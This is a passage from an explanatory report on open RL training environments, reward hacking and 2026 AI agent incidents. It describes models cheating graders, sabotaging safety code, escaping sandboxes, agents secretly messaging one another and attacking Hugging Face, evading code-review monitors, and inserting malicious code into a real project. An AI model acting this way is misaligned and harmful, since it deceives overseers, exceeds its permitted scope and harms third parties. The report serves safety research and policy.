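Some private tasks have no free equivalent. For one set of simulated companies, Mercor hired 256 consultants, bankers and lawyers with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days on the work, for a total of at least 1,280 working days, which a volunteer project would struggle to match. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reports that Mercor has also been looking for failed or acquired start-ups that will sell their code, emails, chat messages and recorded meetings, for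 as much as several hundred thousand dollars. Google has less need to buy such data, because it owns the programs that other laboratories pay to copy and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them.

Private material can leak without its owner choosing to release it. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that a 2026 breach at Mercor may help to erode the American advantage in specialised data.

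## Training experiments on safety

Developers who save money by training on free tasks also inherit the tasks' faults. If many developers use the same faulty environments, their models may all learn the same unwanted behavior. Researchers have studied this problem by training models in flawed environments and observing what they learn. A well-made environment could also help someone build an agent for harmful purposes. The size of this risk depends mainly on what that person could already do without the release.

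### A bicycle without a bird

In OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, a model has to draw an animal riding a vehicle. The default task is to draw a pelican on a bicycle, an informal test that the programmer Simon Willison made popular. The model writes the drawing in SVG, a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates, and is never given the rendered image.

The verifier first rejects obvious cheats, such as writing "a pelican riding a bicycle" on the canvas. It then runs seven geometry checks, such as whether there are two wheels of similar size at the same height. Finally, a second AI model judges whether the picture shows the right animal riding the right vehicle. The judge's verdict makes up 65 percent of the score and the geometry 35 percent. A developer can switch the judge off, in which case only the geometry counts.

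OpenEnv's maintainers trained small models in four runs of 80 steps, three of them with the judge off. They scored 24 new drawings before and after each run with the judge on. The results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters were as follows.

| | Before training (five measurements) | After training, judge off (two runs) | After training, judge on (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score, out of 1 | 0.374 on average | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
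| Judge's score, out of 1 | 0.005 on average | 0.008 and 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Drawings rejected, out of 24 | 3 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

With the judge off, the model learned to write valid SVG and to arrange shapes like a bicycle, but not to draw a bird. A drawing of two equal circles, a bar between them and a blob on top gets full marks on all seven checks, and the model converged on that design.

The maintainers don't call this cheating, because the reward didn't require a bird. But a developer who switched the judge off to save money would see the reward rise throughout training and might think the model was learning the task.

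Switching the judge on did not help. It gave nearly every drawing from such a small model a score of zero, so its scores gave the algorithm almost no way to tell better attempts from worse ones. The maintainers also think the lower weight on geometry weakened the useful part of the reward. That is doubtful, because standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their spread, which would cancel out a smaller weight. There was only one such run, so the poor geometry score could also be due to chance. The judge scored 138 of 139 drawings from leading models above zero, so the same reward may still work for training a large model.

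The scoring program also had two bugs that lowered the scores of correct drawings written in less common ways. Neither bug was visible in the average scores, and the maintainers found them only by looking at the low-scoring pictures. They published the trained weights and all 48 drawings from two of the runs, so outsiders can make the same check.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A poor reward for drawing produces poor drawings, but, more seriously, a capable model that learns to exploit its rewards may also start to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew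 to be vulnerable. One trick was to make the test program exit early with the code that signals success.

The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were. When the team had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

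Three remedies worked. The first was to stop the model from cheating. The second was to make safety training more varied, because training based on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. The third was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With the most effective prompts, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. According to the team, this is because the model no longer learns to associate cheating with misbehaving in general.

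One weakness of this experiment is that the researchers taught the model how to cheat, whereas in normal training it would have to find the tricks itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which the company trained a large model on 80 of its real environments. Models had cheated in some of these during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating.

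In simulations, some based on real break-ins from that summer, the resulting model escaped its sandbox and attacked both internal systems and those of other companies. It also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. In tests without an obvious grader, the trained model seemed well behaved, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem. Another language model generated the result of every action in the simulations, so the trained model might act differently on a real network.

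All 80 environments in the experiment allowed cheating, a much higher share than usual. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems that included broken tasks and faulty settings as well as reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when flawed environments dominate training, but not how many flawed environments it takes to produce the same effect. That number is important for public collections because some of their tasks will always be faulty.

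An incident during normal training suggests that a few environments can be enough to cause milder problems. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. The model had learned this in environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

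Automated monitoring flagged some flawed environments, but they stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the real incidents, though it doesn't consider them the only cause. A small developer that downloads thousands of tasks can't pause its work for a month to inspect them, so it depends on whoever maintains the collection to do so.

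### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to please its grader without cheating. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do the task well. They behave differently only when those aims conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) created such conflicts artificially. The researchers worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers.

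Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in its instructions as part of a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. When the leadership prefers honesty, a model that ignores its grader should break the promise less often, while a reward-seeking model should break it more often because the grader rewards completing the task.

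They ran this test on copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late copy was honest depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As the RL run went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. Its choices changed much less when the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader. This makes it unlikely that the trend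 arose simply because later copies absorbed the documents better.

In a separate experiment, the team compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The trained version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Learning to cheat in one setting had made the model more responsive to graders in others, much as in the Anthropic experiments.

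The o3 results come from a single training run, and outsiders can't repeat them without OpenAI's checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a blogger taking a course in AI safety, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. Reward-seeking may need more RL than Olmo 3 received or a more capable model, or something in o3's environments may have encouraged it. Other researchers can investigate the Olmo result because the code, the documents and every test output are public.

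### What a pooled collection might teach

More varied training is the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, but Højmark and colleagues point out that it does not correct a reward-seeking model. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin around would have corrected this. A reward-seeking model would find and collect the coin wherever it was, earning the full reward every time.

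More varied training could even make reward-seeking more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for how training makes some of a model's traits more common and others rarer. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

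A simpler calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose that in a fraction *p* of its attempts, a model works out what the verifier checks and aims for that. These attempts earn an average reward of *G*, while attempts that simply tackle the task earn *L*. The model's average reward is

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*,

and in a basic form of RL the pressure to increase *p* is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*G* − *L*).

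If *G* is 0.6 and *L* is 0.4, this pressure is about 25 times as strong when *p* is 50 percent as when *p* is 1 percent, so the habit spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

Now suppose the developer can run only 100,000 attempts. With 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts in each and can learn the skills each one needs, which raises *L* and closes the gap. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts in each, so skills that work in just one environment barely improve. In both cases, all 100,000 attempts train the habit of working out what the verifier checks.

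Honest skills can carry over between environments too. A model that learns to read error messages carefully will do better on almost any programming task, which raises *L* everywhere. Which effect is larger depends on how much a model gains from paying attention to the verifier. If verifiers were perfect, *G* might be no higher than *L* and the pressure would disappear, but nothing would remove the reward-seeking that was already there.

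The prediction is about training in general, so applying it to public task collections is an inference. A developer who switched from one set of tasks to Prime Intellect's collection of 23 sets, without adding computing power, would be in the situation the framework describes. Because most of those tasks involve software engineering, a model that learned to guess what hidden tests check, or to search a project's history for the answer, could succeed on a large share of them that way. A developer who added computing power as well might see a smaller effect.

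Pooling also means that developers share the same faults. A loophole in a popular public set of environments can affect models at every laboratory that uses it, whereas a loophole in a laboratory's own environment affects only that laboratory's models. One person who finds a fault in a public set can also fix it for everyone, but the fix does not correct models that have already trained there. Maintainers could help users decide whether to retrain by telling them which past versions were faulty.

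### What an environment adds for someone who means harm

Someone might also use a good environment to train an agent for fraud, break-ins or worse. The marginal-risk test measures how much a release adds to what such people can already do. Suppose that of 100 people who want to train a harmful agent, 60 could succeed today and 62 could with a new environment. The release is responsible for the two extra cases, plus any time it saves the other 60.

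One more coding environment would add almost nothing for someone who already has an open-weight model, training code and enough computing power, and lacks only tasks and a verifier. These are easy to get for ordinary work such as repairing programs. Public collections contain hundreds of thousands of tasks, and an automated pipeline can produce more for a few cents each. HuggingEnvs' *Open RL Environments* offers free instructions that a coding agent can use to turn a plain-English description into a working environment, as well as ready-made examples that let a model run code, play the word game Wordle or operate a Linux desktop. The same person could also download a model already trained on coding tasks.

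The large improvement that Pan and colleagues measured with SWE-Gym does not necessarily contradict this, because they compared a model trained on their tasks with the same model before that training. Estimating marginal risk requires a comparison with a model trained on tasks that the person could have found or built anyway. When SWE-Gym came out in 2024, finding or building such tasks would have taken hundreds of hours, so its release probably added more than a similar one would today.

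Releasing an environment can add much more risk when its verifier contains rare expertise. A specialist may know which results count as success in a dangerous field, and a verifier can apply that knowledge to thousands of attempts without the specialist. Someone with plenty of computing power but no training in the field could not have written the verifier, even with a tool that builds environments from descriptions, because they would not know what to describe. The risk of a release therefore depends on how scarce its knowledge is and whether that knowledge has much use apart from causing harm.

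Further training can also weaken the safeguards that a developer has built into an open-weight model, whichever environment the tasks come from.

The marginal-risk test understates the combined risk of successive releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten environments each enable two more people, every one looks almost harmless, but together they raise the number of people enabled from 60 to 80. A publisher can partly correct for this by assessing a whole collection at once. The test also covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out the race pressure that worried Bostrom.

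An experiment could measure the marginal risk of a particular environment. Several teams would get the same model, training code and computing budget, and half would also get the environment. The others would have to find or build their own tasks. Comparing the resulting agents would show what the environment added. Testers could run the experiment with a harmless task that needs a similar level of expertise.

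### Safety environments since 2017

Researchers have also released environments to study safety. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of small grid worlds. Each world gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one of them, the agent earns a reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping on a square with a bucket makes all the plants look watered. An agent that stays on that square earns a high reward while the plants dry out. The team tested two standard RL algorithms, and both did badly on the hidden scores.

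OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Its simulated robots have to reach goals without running into hazards, and the environment reports collisions as a cost, separate from the reward. If a collision simply took ten points off the reward, an agent might accept many collisions on the way to a valuable goal. Safety Gym instead asks the agent to

maximise total reward, while keeping total cost at or below a limit *d*.

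OpenAI found that the simple method of raising the penalty for collisions until the agent stayed within the limit worked better than an algorithm designed for such problems. This finding contradicted an earlier result, and other researchers could check it in the same environments.

The gridworlds, which DeepMind released in 2017, became useful again once language models could act as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted them to text and tested current models on them. Even without further training, the models earned high visible rewards while doing worse on the hidden scores. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models were capable enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

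Newer environments let researchers compare remedies for cheating. *Steering RL Training* introduces an open coding environment in which a monitor flags suspected cheating. Taking reward away from flagged attempts reduced cheating more than leaving them out of training. But the penalties harmed the model's programming performance more when the monitor made more mistakes, and some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection against learning to cheat. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding that the prompts stopped cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour, which is a different effect.

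Open environments also let outsiders check whether a company's safety method works elsewhere. OpenAI reported in 2026 that RL on realistic scenarios could strengthen traits such as truthfulness. The training improved scores on more than 80 percent of over 50 separate benchmarks, but OpenAI did not disclose the details of its environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version with open models and environments. They reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

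General evaluation tools are also open source. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of language models. Anthropic publishes Petri, in which one AI model tests whether another will misbehave in invented situations that run over several turns. These tools save each group from writing the same software, as Gym did for RL researchers.

### AI agents as safety researchers

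Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used open safety tools in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten known problems in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see which methods had scored best.

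The score was designed to prevent an easy kind of success. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

It then took the geometric mean of the fractions from three to five benchmarks, multiplying the *n* fractions and taking the *n*th root. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

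For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced misbehaviour in conversations run with Petri. When agents tried to improve just one benchmark, the gains did not transfer to others. This is a good reason to have many public safety benchmarks, because it is much harder to do well on several tests of the same problem with a method that exploits the details of one.

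Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and don't treat this as a direct contest. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

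The agents also cheated sometimes. Monitors detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38 runs, which the team excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The true rate could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cases.

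*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published three months earlier, argues that much safety research involves vague questions whose answers people cannot easily judge. Agents could therefore produce convincing work with errors that nobody spots, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone, leading a developer to wrongly believe that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems that already had benchmarks. Their results support using agents on such problems, provided the benchmarks are sound, but this success may not extend to harder problems.

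### Does safety work gain more from openness?

Safety researchers have fewer alternatives to released environments than companies building programming agents do. Those companies can mine millions of public bug reports or pay for private tasks, and they can expect to earn the money back. No comparable public record exists of agents lying to their supervisors, and graduate students have no customers to fund collecting one. Releasing a safety environment is therefore more likely than releasing a programming environment to enable work that nobody would otherwise have done.

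Much of the software for safety research also helps capabilities research, though. Chen and colleagues published the code for their automated researchers. Somebody could replace the benchmarks for deception and flattery with ones for programming, and the agents would search for training methods in the same way. They might do better there, since programming has far more tasks with clear answers. Releasing this code probably helps safety more than capabilities only if well-funded laboratories already have similar systems for improving capabilities, which seems likely.

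Openness can do more damage to a safety test than to a test of ability. If a model has trained on a public programming benchmark, its developer will overestimate its skill, but customers will soon notice. If it has trained on a public test for deception, it may behave well only in situations that resemble the test, and nobody may notice until it does harm. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model, which tries to do what the grader wants, can get an excellent score on a safety test without being safe. Keeping a test secret does not by itself make it reliable. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its private checks before release gave no warning of the misbehaviour behind its 2026 incidents.

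The strongest evidence about what RL can teach came from inside companies. Anthropic used its own production environments, and Apollo had access to OpenAI's unreleased copies of o3. Others have mostly used open models, such as Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS-20B, to test those findings. Safety researchers might therefore gain more from copies of models saved during training, and from environments known to be faulty, than from another large set of working tasks. If a laboratory withdraws an environment because models cheat in it, researchers can use it unrepaired to study how cheating spreads, provided it is clearly labelled as unsuitable for training real products. Competitors would gain little from it unless they repaired it.

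## Security incidents and decisions about what to withhold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. Faulty tasks in the benchmark OpenAI was running, ExploitGym, contributed to the break-in. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on its own computers with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release.

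### What the agents did and why

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the AI evaluation nonprofit and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most of those active at the time went along with it because it might help the group, while a few refused.

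In an early timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal answers. OpenAI's first statement was similar, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. METR's investigators found instead that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most already had their flags, which can be worked out from ExploitGym's public code. But the benchmark's published paper describes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended weakness, and the agents expected to fail it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include this check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

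The records were too long for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the general findings.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance whether an agent can exploit a given weakness. Broken tasks mostly distort the score in a coding benchmark,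 but in ExploitGym they gave persistent agents with hacking skills a reason to look for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. In its later timeline, the company said the only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens.

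Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights and paused RL training on models it planned to deploy. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Some agents also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The data's owners had decided to withhold it, but agents in another company's test made it public.

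### The risk of a shared hub

The agents got into Hugging Face through the service that processes users' datasets, which the company describes as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". A hub for environments is exposed in the same way, since it exists to accept and run files from strangers.

A hub also holds many developers' work in one place, so one break-in can affect all of them. Tampering may be worse than theft. Suppose an intruder changed the verifier of a popular coding environment so that it gave a slightly higher reward to programs without a password check. Every developer who downloaded the new version would train on the altered reward, and their average scores might look normal. Nothing like this happened in July. Developers can protect themselves by using a fixed version of each environment and checking its digital fingerprint before training.

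But a large hub can afford better security than most of its users. Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company fixed the weakness for all its users at once. If a thousand small laboratories hosted their own environments, an intruder would gain less from breaching each one, but many might be poorly defended.

Open code had a limited role in this incident. The agents escaped from a closed test on OpenAI's private infrastructure, which ExploitGym's maintainers did not help run. OpenAI mainly blames the model's training, the seemingly impossible tasks and the safeguards it had left off. It later found in testing that adding ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to this evaluation, would have alerted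 staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Publishing ExploitGym's code helped the agents cheat, since they used it to work out the flags. The benchmark's developers could have prevented this without keeping the whole program secret. Cryptographers design systems that remain secure when everything except a key is public. A benchmark can follow the same rule if each tester generates the flags from a private key. Anyone could then inspect the verifier without being able to calculate the flags from it.

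Openness also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. Its staff wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. This is an argument for open models, but it has little bearing on whether to release environments.

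### Tests that reach the live internet

In several other incidents in 2026, agents working on tests affected people who had never agreed to take part. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (13 November 2026) describes three events in October involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During an outside alignment evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. According to the report, they did not access any private data.

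A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Some agents had wrongly concluded from faulty instructions that the exercise had no permitted solution, much like the agents given impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

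Public benchmarks can also lead agents to other people's websites. Researchers from the nonprofit Transluce and elsewhere found crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The Education Department's site received more than 200,000 requests from agents in one day. The statistics they were looking for appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The researchers could not say with confidence who was running the agents, and they found no case in which the agents had reached non-public information.

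Private tests have caused similar trouble. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation in which a model had to help a dishonest employee steal data from a fictional company. The developers later discovered that the company's name matched a real internet domain, which an outside reader might have noticed before anyone ran the test. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta confirmed that an evaluator had mistakenly given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company. Anthropic likewise attributed incidents with three of its models to failures in the harness and in operations.

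An agent can only attack a stranger's website if its environment has a route to the internet. An open-source environment in a sealed container is safer in this respect than a secret one with an unfiltered connection. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

### The leak at Mercor

Companies that keep environments private assume they can control who sees them. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and the data supplier Mercor was one of the victims. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*). The attackers reportedly took four terabytes of data, including source code, database records and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's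 AI systems (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*).

According to *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, the exposed material included information about AI training, and Meta stopped working with Mercor. These accounts don't establish whether the stolen files included complete environments with working tasks and verifiers. The case is therefore good evidence that private training data can leak but weaker evidence that a rival could have trained on it.

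The LiteLLM attack also illustrates a danger of shared open software. Malicious code entered LiteLLM through a package it depended on and affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). A library that thousands of companies install automatically is an attractive target. The same could happen to a popular interface for environments, because it runs inside training systems that may hold valuable credentials. Closed environments often depend on these libraries too, so keeping the tasks private does not remove the risk.

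The chance of keeping a test private falls as more organisations hold a copy. If each of *k* holders has an independent probability *q* of leaking it in a given year, the probability that it stays private for *t* years is

(1 − *q*)^(*kt*).

With *q* at 1 percent, a test with five holders has a 90 percent chance of staying private for two years, and one with 50 holders has a 37 percent chance. These figures treat the risks as independent, which they are not, since a single compromised library can expose many holders at once. A benchmark's owner may also never learn of a leak. People may then keep trusting high scores on a secret test after some developers have obtained the answers, whereas they are already suspicious of high scores on a public one.

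### Why the cases give no rate of harm

The number of incidents that become public depends on more than how often agents cause harm. It is roughly

*N* × *h* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of runs, *h* is the fraction in which an agent does something harmful, and *c* is the share of those cases that somebody notices and discloses. Ten reports could come from 10,000 runs with harm in one of every 1,000 and full disclosure. They could also come from a million runs with harm in one of every 10,000 and disclosure of only a tenth. The rate of harm is ten times as high in the first case, but the news coverage would look the same.

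Companies vary widely in how much they disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often, or the company may publish more about them. Another 18 cases come from METR's own evaluations. Staff chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions they had judged to be cheating. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

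Disclosure can also take months. On 18 July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while it was inventing practice tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The cluster of reports in autumn 2026 may therefore partly be the result of companies and researchers searching old records after the attack on Hugging Face.

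Unusually, AISI published the number of runs in its incident. Agents acted outside the exercise in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. The figures imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The models also had open internet access and no misuse filters. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely this behaviour is in other conditions.

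Measuring the effect of openness would require comparing incident rates in open and closed environments, across runs with similar models and safeguards. Even classifying environments as open or closed would be difficult. ExploitGym, for example, had a public paper and code, but its data was private on a shared hub, and its operator was private.

### Four ways to release a hazardous test

Developers of biology and hacking tests have to decide how much of each test to publish. *Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Its developers released it in full because they judged that a reproducible public test was worth the risk of misuse.

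Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published *The WMDP Benchmark*, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They made the questions less dangerous than the knowledge they wanted to measure by asking about earlier steps or neighbouring subjects and removing questions they considered too sensitive. Anyone can therefore run the test, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help build a weapon. Researchers had to request access to a collection of biology texts for experiments on making models forget information.

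Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) were more restrictive with the *Virology Capabilities Test*, publishing the results and some sample questions but not the full set of 322. The questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories, where the same advice could help a vaccine researcher or somebody trying to make a weapon. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly, compared with an average of 22.1 percent for virologists on questions in their own specialities. The public can therefore see that models have become skilled at such work without getting the questions and answers that could be used to train another one.

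| Form of release | Outside researchers | Rival developers | People who mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Can find faults, repeat results and build on the work | Can train on the tasks | Can do the same, and the owner cannot take the material back |
| Access by application | Can do most of this if the owner approves them | May get access, usually with limits on its use | Must deceive the owner or steal a copy |
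| Delayed release | Must wait, then can do everything | Lose time but eventually catch up | Gain less if the danger has passed by then |
| Results only | Learn the scores but cannot check them | Learn how strong other models are | Learn which models are most capable |

Delaying publication works best for tests based on software weaknesses, because publishing a weakness does much less harm once the company has fixed it and most users have installed the new version. A dangerous virus can't be fixed this way, so a biology task may be nearly as hazardous in five years as it is today. Delay gives governments time to improve vaccines and screening, but nobody can be sure when it will be safe to publish.

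Access by application seems a reasonable compromise, but the owner may turn down students, foreign researchers or critics, and small laboratories may not have the legal staff to negotiate terms. Every approval also creates another copy that could leak. The owner can reduce that risk by running applicants' models itself, as with a held-out test.

The owner could also let a few independent inspectors see everything. When METR investigated at OpenAI, for example, its team planned to stay for two days, but the first data it received was incomplete, and it returned twice. METR used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied free, and took no other payment. It acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions about the report. Inspectors of a private benchmark would face similar pressure if the owner could choose whether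 to invite them again.

Withholding makes most sense for verifiers that contain rare knowledge about causing harm, because releasing them adds the most risk. Even then, a developer could, for example, publish the interface, the scoring method and harmless sample tasks, and withhold only the dangerous tasks and their answers. Outsiders could then find general faults in the scoring program, but not errors in the hidden answers.

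### What the law covers

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI models and systems, so a company that releases an environment has few specific rules to follow. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A coding environment that runs fixed tests normally falls into neither category. An environment that uses a language model as a judge contains such a model, but the rest of it is ordinary software.

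The Act's best-known open-source exemptions therefore have little bearing on environments, because they exempt products that the Act would otherwise regulate. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to certain transparency rules. Article 53(2) spares developers of open models some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk.

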